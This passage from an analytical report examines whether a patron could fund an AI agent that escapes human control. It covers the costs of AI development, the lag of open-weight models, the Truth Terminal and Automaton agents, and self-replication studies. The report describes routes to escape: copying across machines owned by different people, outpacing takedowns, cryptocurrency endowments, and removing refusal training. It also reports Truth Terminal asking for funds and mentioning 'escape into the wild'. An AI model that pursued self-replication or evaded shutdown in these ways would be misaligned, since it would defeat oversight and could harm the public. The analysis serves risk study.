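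But cooling the planet by about 0.1°C for a year would take 100 million balloons, each carrying ten kilograms of sulphur dioxide, or more than 270,000 launches a day. At the paper's estimate of $5 per kilogram, this would cost $5 billion a year, about four times as much as using aircraft. Cooling the planet noticeably would also take more helium than the world produces, unless the balloons used another gas. An operation that large could not be kept secret, even if the police could not catch everyone involved.

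### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The low cost estimates for Greenfinger left out what it would take to keep the project going while powerful governments tried to stop it. An estimate of the cost of building an AI agent could easily have the same gap, because a patron who can pay for the agent may still have no way to keep it running. The private attempts also suggest that small unauthorised actions come well before large ones, and that governments usually respond afterwards. Canada's search and Mexico's announcement each came months later.

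Greenfinger would want to keep control of the cooling. He would direct the flights himself and could change the plan if the rains failed somewhere, and the cooling would fade within a few years if he stopped paying. The debate about him therefore offers no evidence about whether a patron would give up control. George's iron is closer to an ungoverned release in one respect, since nobody could retrieve it, but it dispersed in the sea and could not sustain itself.

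The physical obstacles are also much weaker for software. A fleet of several hundred aircraft would take years to build in view of other countries, and would need fuel, spare parts and crews for as long as the cooling continued. An AI agent needs no airfield and costs almost nothing to copy, and a patron could put copies in several countries before anyone noticed. Closing one airbase would disrupt a geoengineering programme, but shutting down one computer would achieve little if the agent was also running elsewhere. Parson's argument that only a state could protect such a project therefore does not carry over directly, because an agent might survive without military protection by hiding and copying itself.

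Even so, an agent needs computers and electricity to run. The most capable models need expensive chips, most of them in data centres whose owners can switch them off, and somebody has to keep paying the bills.

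## Stable Diffusion, DeepSeek and Meta's hiring: what private money has bought in AI

Emad Mostaque, Liang Wenfeng and Mark Zuckerberg have each spent heavily on AI models, and none of them is an extremist. Mostaque paid for the computing behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, Liang funded the Chinese company DeepSeek from his own fortune, and Zuckerberg offered individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to join Meta. Their projects, which were legal and mostly public, show how much AI skill costs on top of computers and electricity, and what money can't buy.

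### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the American company Runway developed it, and LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the captioned images used to train the model. Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager, provided the computers through his company, Stability AI. The researchers had already published their method and mainly lacked computing power, so he did not need to know how to build such a model.

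Mostaque said that training had taken 150,000 hours of chip time on 256 Nvidia A100s, which would have cost about $600,000 at market prices, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. With all the chips running, the training would take about three and a half weeks. He guessed that OpenAI's competing DALL-E 2 had needed around a million hours. The $600,000 is his own figure and covers only computing time, not salaries or the years of university research behind the method.

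Running Stability AI cost far more than training Stable Diffusion. According to an article on the company's website, its cluster had more than 4,000 A100s. The article also cited a report that operations and cloud computing had cost over $50 million. Outside investors contributed $101 million in October 2022. A year later, an internal forecast that Forbes saw and OSNews quoted projected that Stability would spend $99 million on computing in 2023, or 165 times the stated cost of training Stable Diffusion. The company had underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay $7 million for August on time. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024.

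Stability released Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022. Within six days, as Willison recorded at the time, users had run the model on Apple laptops and turned a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* into a rough 3D animation. DALL-E 2 blocked requests for sexual or violent images, but the version of Stable Diffusion that people ran at home did not.

The backer soon had little say over the model. That October Runway published version 1.5 on its own. Stability asked Hugging Face, the website hosting it, to take it down, then withdrew the request. In November Stability released version 2, trained on data from which it had filtered most sexual images, but many users stayed with the older versions, which Stability could not change. Runway deleted version 1.5 from its own page in 2024, but by then other people had copies and kept sharing them.

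This release shows that a backer with no wish to harm anyone may permanently give up control of an AI model, even within months of paying for it. It was not an ungoverned release in the scenario's sense, because model weights do nothing until somebody runs them.

### DeepSeek

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates. Until June 2026 the company relied entirely on his personal wealth, according to The Information. For three years he paid for a leading AI laboratory without answering to outside investors, and a wealthy ideologue would have the same freedom.

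In December 2024 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model put the final training run at 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report said that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the purchase of chips, though many people took it for the full cost of creating the model. High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 A100 chips before DeepSeek existed. A patron who set aside $5.6 million to copy V3 could have paid for the final training run, but not for the work needed to make it succeed.

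The sums have since grown so large that even Liang, one of the richest people in AI, could not keep DeepSeek near the front on his own money. When the company first took outside money, he put in about 20 billion yuan (some $3 billion) himself, according to The Decoder. By October 2026 it had raised about 100 billion yuan more. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* notes that this still left it far behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which had each raised more than $100 billion. DeepSeek also plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*.

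Liang also brought technical skill. He has a master's degree from Zhejiang University and by 2008 was leading a small team that used machine learning for trading, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. He is also listed as an author on several DeepSeek research papers. He could therefore judge applicants and results himself, which reduces the principal–agent problem, and his hedge fund gave him a working research team to start from. Most billionaires have neither advantage, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what someone who could not read the papers would achieve with the same money.

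Money did not keep everyone at DeepSeek, though more people chose to stay than to leave. *DeepSeek Before V4* lists several core members who left in late 2025 and early 2026, including a main author of the R1 model that made the company famous and a main author of its first language model, whom Tencent hired.

DeepSeek still gives its models away. V4, which it released in April 2026, was the largest open-weight model up to then and runs on Huawei's chips, and V4.1 Flash followed in September. Liang has told investors that he will keep developing open models and that advancing the technology matters more to him than profit. He has kept control of the company, although he gives up control of each model when it is released. Most of the first outside investors got no voting rights and cannot sell their shares for five years, though a state-backed fund kept its vote. Liang still held 67.4 percent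 of the company in November, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*.

### Meta's hiring

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot overrule him. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4, an open-weight model that disappointed many developers, and he started recruiting in person.

Fortune (2025) reported that Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, as part of a deal that brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Ruoming Pang left Apple for a Meta package reportedly worth more than $200 million. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), citing New York Times figures, reports that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of the University of Washington, got $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million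 in the first. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years and adds that Zuckerberg visited candidates at home. Meta also hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI.

Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year. A patron with $10 million could have afforded him for about two months.

Wired reported that Meta had made offers of between $200 million and more than $1 billion to staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and that nobody had accepted. According to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed*, a Meta spokesman replied that the company had approached only a handful of people there, that one offer was sizeable and that the details were wrong. Andrew Tulloch, one of the start-up's founders, refused at first but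 moved to Meta that October. By September 2026 he was leaving Meta. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new Muse models.

Meta went from a disappointing model to nearly the best in 18 months. Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 155 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, against 156 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. Meta released two more models in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims the best performance yet on personal and professional agent tasks. The stronger of the two scored 56 on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

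It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the new staff, because Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, including on a gigawatt-scale data centre. The researchers would have achieved much less without the chips, but Llama 4 suggests the chips alone were not enough.

A patron with a secret project would recruit from the same people on far worse terms. Meta could offer legal work, enormous computing power, well-known colleagues and a public result, and some researchers still refused. Researchers at this level are already rich or soon will be, so extra pay matters less to them. The patron would probably have to find one who shared the ideology, and there may be none. But these prices are for people who can improve on the best models, and a patron content with a slightly older model can download one that such people have already made.

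### How far the free models trail

Several organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to reach the level of the best closed ones, which run only on their developers' servers. Epoch AI averages the gap across its general index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, its American counterpart, also examined GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, covers the later GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index to place Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

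| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 | About 3 months |

The figures depend partly on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3 because no better open model had come out in between. The figures also show no steady trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed, while Epoch AI's average gap in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

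The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates it at up to nine months and cites American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation (training one model on another's output). The gap may also look smaller than it is because developers train towards well-known tests. In November Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that laboratories cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new index and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 65, though the new version also gives weight to different skills.

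For a patron, the lag matters less than whether a free model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Even if the lag is nine months, a patron who waits that long gets, free and without supervision, what the richest laboratories are selling now. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, its developers permanently lose the means to monitor users, ban them or improve its safeguards. The delay does help defenders, who can use the stronger closed models first to find and repair weaknesses.

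### Training, adapting and operating

Training a model from scratch takes the rarest skill. The staff have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, choose and clean the data, and guess from small experiments which designs will still work at a much larger scale. DeepSeek and Meta show what this costs, but a patron who uses open weights avoids that expense.

Adapting a finished model means giving it further training to change how it behaves. This takes far less computing than building one, and many ordinary machine-learning engineers know how to do it. Hobbyists were adapting Stable Diffusion within weeks of its release. AISI found that the open models it tested showed little resistance to carrying out hacking tasks, and notes that people with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

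It is harder to predict what the adapted model will do in untested situations. Further training can also damage abilities the engineer wanted to keep. Aum's leaders wrongly believed for years that Endo had made their anthrax dangerous. A patron with no technical knowledge could be just as wrong about an AI model, although an engineer can run a thousand tests on it in an afternoon.

Operating an agent for months is more like running a small online business than doing AI research. Somebody has to keep the machines working, protect the accounts, pay the bills, and notice when the agent has been repeating the same mistake for days. Thousands of system administrators have most of these skills, and hiring one costs a tiny fraction of what Meta paid for its AI hires.

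The computing is cheap too. In AISI's tests, a long run that processed 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One such run every day for a year would cost about $17,000 with GLM-5.2 or $430 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and a patron who did not want to depend on any company's service would pay more for private machines. But even at 20 times the higher yearly cost, $10 million would last almost 30 years.

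An ungoverned release changes this because the administrator is gone afterwards. The agent must do that person's job itself, or it stops at the first fault it cannot repair. Money spent on good operators before the release helps afterwards only through what they built into the agent.

### Whether AI can replace the hired experts

A patron might hope to replace most of the staff with AI, and in software this has become realistic. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced about 100,000 lines of code, which could compile the core of the Linux operating system. A team of people would normally have needed far longer. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking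 tasks four months after Opus 4.6 was released.

Free models have also done work for which human specialists are scarce and expensive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack unrepaired versions of the Firefox browser by using security fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

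AI replaced a great deal of labour in both projects, but the person in charge was still an expert who knew what a good result looked like. Carlini is a well-known security researcher, and by his own account he put most of his effort into the tests that told the agents whether their code worked. With poor tests, the agents would have solved the wrong problem. He could also check their output against an existing compiler. Even so, new features often broke old ones towards the end, and the result still relied on another compiler for one step. The Firefox study had a team of six, and success was easy to judge because an attack either works or does not.

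A patron building an agent to survive alone would have no existing example to compare it with, and no quick test of whether it would last six months. A rich person who cannot program would have to rely on an AI system's own report that the work is finished, much as Asahara relied on Endo's. Hiring one competent engineer would solve much of this problem and would be easier to keep secret than hiring ten. AI's most important effect on the scenario may be that it reduces the number of people a patron has to trust, perhaps to one, or to none if the patron is an engineer, as Liang is.

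The patron's choice of model affects that secrecy. The developer of a closed model can look for misuse and cut off a customer. Running an open-weight model on private machines avoids such monitoring, but the model's capabilities will be several months behind those of closed models.

AI does worse at long tasks when nobody has set out the steps or defined success. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, even though no defenders were trying to stop it. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

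Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test that uses a complicated board game to see whether AI systems get better with practice, and the systems struggled to learn from experience. Newer models may do better, and a board game is a narrow test. But an agent that cannot build up tacit knowledge has to be released with nearly everything it will ever need to know. Nobody can correct such an agent after an ungoverned release, whereas a company could correct it every week.

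## Truth Terminal and Automaton: AI agents given money of their own

Two public projects have tried parts of the scenario by giving AI agents their own money. In July 2024 the American billionaire Marc Andreessen gave about $50,000 to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen published Automaton, software for agents meant to earn their running costs and copy themselves. Neither project involved an extreme ideology.

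Truth Terminal and Automaton both relied on cryptocurrency, because a bank has to know who its customer is and an AI system has no legal identity. Any person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people combine the two technologies, mentions two features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI: anyone can open an account and move money without registering, and nobody can reverse a payment.

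### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal posts jokes, obscenities and manifestos on the social network X, where it first appeared on June 17, 2024. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand, made it. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) gives the fullest account, though much of it relies on Ayrey's own claims.

The bot grew out of an experiment in which Ayrey let chatbots talk to each other in endless loops. With some encouragement from him, one of these conversations produced a mock scripture about a notorious obscene picture from the early web. Ayrey then further trained Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on transcripts of his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus, which he had used as a kind of diary. He told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the training material came to perhaps 500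 megabytes, little enough for one person to collect.

A program that Ayrey calls World Interface lets the bot open applications on a computer, browse the web and exchange messages with other AI systems. The bot reads its X feed and drafts several replies, and Ayrey chooses which one to publish. If it is about to post something truly harmful, such as a call to riot, he prompts it for alternatives. He says he tries to pick the reply that best represents the model's intent, and that letting it post alone would be easy but "irresponsible". Truth Terminal is only partly autonomous, since a person approves each post.

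Andreessen, who co-founded the web company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found the account in the summer of 2024 and began chatting with it. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot asked him for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 as a reserve in case it could no longer earn money. Another of its posts mentioned "a chance to escape into the wild". Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent the bitcoin on July 9, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). He later described it as an unconditional grant.

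The bot needed human help to receive the money. When Andreessen asked for a bitcoin address, it made one up, according to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, and anything he sent there would have been lost. Ayrey had to create a real wallet and correct the post. The first $1,000 went to Ayrey in return for giving the bot access to an image generator.

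It is unclear how independent Andreessen thought the bot was. Ayrey says Andreessen first checked with him privately that it was truly autonomous. In Protos's view, Andreessen knew he was giving money to a person, and both men played up the story for fun. Andreessen did not respond when the BBC asked him. Either way, he publicly funded a partly autonomous agent and kept no say over how the money was used. But the sum was trivial for him, and the bot had a known owner who could switch it off at any moment, so the gift does not suggest that Andreessen would have wanted an agent nobody could stop.

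His attention probably helped the project more than his money did. Helm reported for The Information that the account had a few dozen followers until he took an interest. By October 2025, it had nearly 250,000.

### A fortune made by other people

On October 10, 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, after the obscene picture. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke, and its price depends almost entirely on attention. Ayrey had the model generate several responses to see whether it would endorse the coin. Nearly all of them did, so he approved the post.

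Ayrey denied that he or the bot had created the GOAT cryptocurrency, though many people believed that an AI system had launched it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute it to an anonymous developer. By their account, GOAT's total value reached about $300 million within two weeks. It passed $1 billion a month after the launch, then fell to around $80 million.

Traders sent GOAT and hundreds of other memecoins to the bot's wallet, hoping that it would promote them. Walker gives two figures for the peak value of its holdings in 2025, $50 million and $66 million. Much of this wealth existed only on paper. When the portfolio stood at $43 million, CryptoRank noted that it held more than 500 different memecoins and that selling them would have made them nearly worthless. Another agent could not count on speculators to give it a similar fortune.

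Ayrey wrote that he managed the bot's wallet himself and would hand it over to a trust or similar body, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He promised to leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions about them. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's stake in another memecoin privately, on condition that the tokens would be "held responsibly". In early 2025 he set up the Truth Collective, which is meant to own the wallets until the law allows AI systems to own property. In October 2025 Walker described it as a non-profit that was still being formed. Ayrey and his colleagues, rather than the bot, therefore appear to control the money.

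People also protected the bot. Hackers used forged documents to impersonate Ayrey to the company that managed his web domain, and on October 29, 2024, they took over his personal X account and advertised their own memecoin. Ayrey was on holiday in Thailand, where his chief technology officer and head of security woke him at his hotel. The wallets were safe, but he needed three days to recover the account, and the bot's assets were moved to a more secure wallet. An agent without an owner would have no such staff and could not prove its identity to a company that hackers had deceived.

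### Automaton

Wen announced in February 2026 that he had created the first AI system able to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. He argued in an essay that AI systems are limited by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence. ChainCatcher quotes him as saying that they can write a program but cannot rent a server or register a web address until a person logs in and pays. He wanted an internet whose users are AI agents, which he called Web 4.0, and expected agents to eventually outnumber people.

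An Automaton agent starts with a wallet and an instruction from its creator, and is supposed to find paid work. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's documentation, describes what happens when the balance reaches zero: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A successful agent can set up a copy with its own wallet and instructions. Agents can also rewrite their own code, except for three fixed rules. The first rule forbids harming people, even if the agent could not otherwise survive.

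These agents are less independent than the project implies by calling them "sovereign". Their creators have the right to inspect every change they make. The agents run on Conway Cloud, a service belonging to the same project. Most of the models Conway Cloud offers come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whoever runs the service could presumably switch off every agent on it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network that supplies the agents' wallets, objected on February 19. He argued that lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He thought that for now it produced "slop", or worthless output, when AI could be solving people's problems. Once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, he thought,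 the longer distance would increase the risk of an irreversible outcome that was bad for humanity. He wanted developers to choose AI's direction instead of speeding it up.

Buterin also complained that these supposedly sovereign agents depended on models from highly centralised companies, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*. His two objections are in tension, because this dependence lets the companies cut off an agent that causes harm.

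Wen argued that building such agents openly, where other people can watch, is safer than building them in secret. Nader Dabit, who works with software developers in the cryptocurrency industry, also replied to Buterin. According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, he argued that the people who had moved the field forward had mostly done so by releasing strange things before anyone understood why they mattered. The article sympathised with both sides and favoured more such experiments, but in controlled settings.

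Openness helps outsiders find faults in the software, but it also lets anyone copy the code and remove the three rules. Wen could not take those copies back. His argument is stronger for a laboratory experiment than for software that strangers can run with real money.

There are no reliable figures on how the agents did. In TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview from the week of the launch, Wen says thousands were running and repeatedly checking for updates to their code. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* recorded 4,524 "stars" about three months after the launch, but a star is a bookmark on the website that hosts the code and doesn't show that anyone ran it.

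Wen would not say which ways of earning money worked. He said an agent with a profitable method would keep it secret, as a human trader would. That may be true, but without those details his claims are impossible to check. He expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well, as start-ups do. No independent source shows that any agent covered its costs for long, or what happened to most of them.

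He also said that the server credits he bought, $1,000 at a time, ran out within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He may have been buying capacity in advance and charging the agents for it. Otherwise, he was funding agents that were supposed to support themselves.

Starting in 2024, an earlier project, Spore.fun, let AI agents reproduce and compete with each other. Qu, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that most such projects have a single source of income, usually launching memecoins, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

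### What a viable agent needs

A viable agent needs income, computing power, upkeep and a way to survive attempts to shut it down. Qu and colleagues set a similar standard but also require the agent to earn its own money. They describe four levels on the way to that standard.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
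| 2 | Hold money and earn at least as much as it spends | The owner of the machine switches it off |
| 3 | Set up copies on other machines | People remove copies faster than new ones appear, or conditions change and the agent cannot adapt |
| 4 | Also change its own methods and code as conditions change | No single administrator can stop it |

By this scale, Truth Terminal is a level 1 agent with a lot of money, and Automaton was an attempt to reach the higher levels. Qu and colleagues argue that a level 4 agent could soon exist because the separate technologies already do, though they do not claim that anyone has built one. But combining those technologies is hard, because a fault in any of them can stop the whole agent.

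**Income.** An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(computing) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term is the money wasted on failed attempts, which can make an unreliable agent expensive even if each attempt is cheap. Qu and colleagues cite the developer of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, which says the model costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that rate, an agent working around the clock would need to earn $168 a week to cover its running cost. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, just enough to cover that cost. But the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder and covers only one week, and an agent that floods a website with posts may soon lose its account.

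Agents did badly on more demanding work. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of real freelance projects, the best agent completed 2.5 percent to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent does not need to be good at most jobs if it finds one profitable niche. They worry that the niche might be fraud, even if the agent's maker intended nothing illegal, because an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to earn more may find that crime pays better.

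**Computing.** An agent needs machines powerful enough to run its model, and every machine has an owner. If the agent rents them, the rental company has to keep accepting its payments. If its sponsor bought them, they are in a building with an address and an electricity bill. Money can keep the agent running only while the owner or landlord cooperates.

Agents often work from their own earlier output, so a small mistake can become an assumption in later steps and eventually ruin the work. An agent can try to repair itself by changing its instructions or code, but Qu and colleagues note that such changes may break things that used to work. With no engineer to undo a bad change, the agent has to notice the problem itself, possibly using the same faulty judgement that caused it.

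**Surviving shutdown attempts.** Qu and colleagues express the condition for level 3 as a race, in which new copies have to appear faster than other people remove them:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose an agent has 30 working copies and loses three a day. It will be gone in 30 days if it adds two a day, but it will grow if it adds four. In practice the rates would change as the agent and investigators reacted to each other. Copies of the same agent are also likely to behave alike, so investigators who learn to recognise one could find the rest more quickly.

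This concern is older than Automaton. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do, considered what would happen if agents outside anyone's control earned money, acquired computers and multiplied. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale unless the authorities stepped in early, though it based this finding on reasoning about future models rather than on a test.

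RepliBench, a study AISI published in April 2025, tested AI models on 20 groups of tasks involved in self-replication. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep working. In December 2025 AISI reported success rates of more than 60 percent for two newer models, but still thought a real attempt at self-replication was unlikely to succeed.

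These tests show fast progress on separate steps in controlled conditions. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could complete the steps in sequence and then survive for months while people searched for it. The tests allowed ten attempts, but a real agent might be detected on its first. The 2025 results also leave out the stronger models of 2026, so AISI's reassurance may be as out of date as its scores.

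### Why a wallet is not enough

An agent has *execution autonomy* when no administrator can stop it by switching off the machines it runs on. A wallet lets an agent pay its bills without human help, but it does not provide execution autonomy. If the machine's owner turns it off, the agent stops and the money stays in the wallet, unspent. Qu and colleagues make the same point about level 2, where an agent can be rich and still have only one place to run.

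Some cryptocurrency technology comes close to execution autonomy, but only for small programs. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and it can also run simple programs called smart contracts. No single operator controls the blockchain, so none can stop these programs. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though other blockchains have had several. But the computers on a blockchain usually all repeat the same calculation. This is practical for a payment, but a large AI model would require far too much computation, so it has to run elsewhere, on machines that somebody can turn off.

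Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to prevent others from tampering with a program or reading its secrets. An agent could keep its wallet key there, but the program would still stop if the machine lost power.

Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. They think researchers still need to find out which of these dangers are realistic. They also warn that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only, so an agent that seemed decentralised might depend on one company that a court could order to switch it off.

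An agent would come closer to execution autonomy by running copies of itself on machines with different owners. Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments could therefore make such agents rarer but could not rule them out. They are right that such agents cannot be ruled out, since no authority controls every computer. However, an agent that survives on one neglected machine is a much smaller problem than one that keeps growing. Police and technology companies have worked together to take down botnets, networks of hijacked computers that spanned many countries, though the work was slow and some of the networks came back.

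### What $10 million would buy

A patron could give an agent an endowment so that it wouldn't need to earn money. One agent costs about $730 a month at a dollar an hour, which is a developer's own figure for a cheap model under favourable conditions. The cost in this scenario would probably be higher. The second row of the table below assumes $25,000 a month for private machines, a stronger model and some spare copies. None of the rows accounts for interest or changing prices.

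| Monthly cost | What it pays for | How long $10 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $730 | One agent at $1 an hour | About 1,140 years |
| $25,000 | An assumed allowance for better equipment and spare copies | 33 years |
| $100,000 | Four times that allowance | 8 years |
| $730,000 | 1,000 copies at $1 an hour each | 14 months |

At the lowest rate, Andreessen's $50,000 would run one agent for more than five years. Someone with ordinary savings could pay for a single cheap agent, so great wealth is needed only for stronger models or many copies. The last row shows that uncontrolled copying would quickly exhaust the endowment unless the copies earned money. That fits Wen's story of $1,000 disappearing in minutes, since 5,000 agents at a dollar an hour would spend that much in 12 minutes.

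The money also has to keep its value. GOAT lost more than 90 percent of its peak value within a year. At $25,000 a month, a $10 million endowment would last 33 years, but if it were held in memecoins and shrank to $800,000, it would last less than three. Stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, avoid this problem, and Automaton agents use them to pay their bills. But the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them. Ordinary investments would earn interest, but a bank or broker would want a named owner.

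An endowment would meet the need for income and help with computing, but it would do little for upkeep. An agent released in 1993 with enough money for 33 years would still be running software in 2026 that was written before most people had heard of the web. An agent might hire people to repair its software, and some websites already let AI agents hire humans. It would then have a principal–agent problem of its own, and it would be even less able than a secretive patron to check the work or go to court.

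Giving an agent money does not give it good judgement either. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, built by an OpenAI employee, had been running for three days when someone on X jokingly asked it for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent was supposed to make small gifts. According to 林田's Japanese news report, *AI取引ボットが約3800万円を誤送金、ミームコイン市場で波紋*, it instead sent its entire holding of more than 52 million tokens, worth about $250,000 on paper, apparently because of a bug or a misplaced decimal point. The recipient sold most of them within minutes for about $40,000. Nobody could reverse the payment, and the loss would have been greater if the agent had held more money.

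The endowment would also be exposed to seizure, as bin Laden's inheritance was. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should allow courts to freeze or take an agent's funds, while people who help to deploy it remain liable. But they say nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself. A court would have to act through companies such as stablecoin issuers, currency exchanges and the owners of the machines. They could not always recover the money, but they might make it useless to the agent.

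Commercial projects are a poor guide to how a wealthy ideologue would fund an agent. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer agents that share a wallet with them or pay them part of the profits, at least at first. A shared wallet also lets the developer cut off the agent's money. An ideologue who wanted no profit would have no financial reason to keep these arrangements, but would still need some other motive to give them up.

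An endowment would also remove a safeguard that Wen built into Automaton. An agent that does nothing people will pay for runs out of money and stops, without anyone having to find it. With a $10 million endowment, a useless or harmful agent could run for years unless it broke down or somebody switched it off.

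## Way of the Future and Tornado Cash: who would want a release nobody controls

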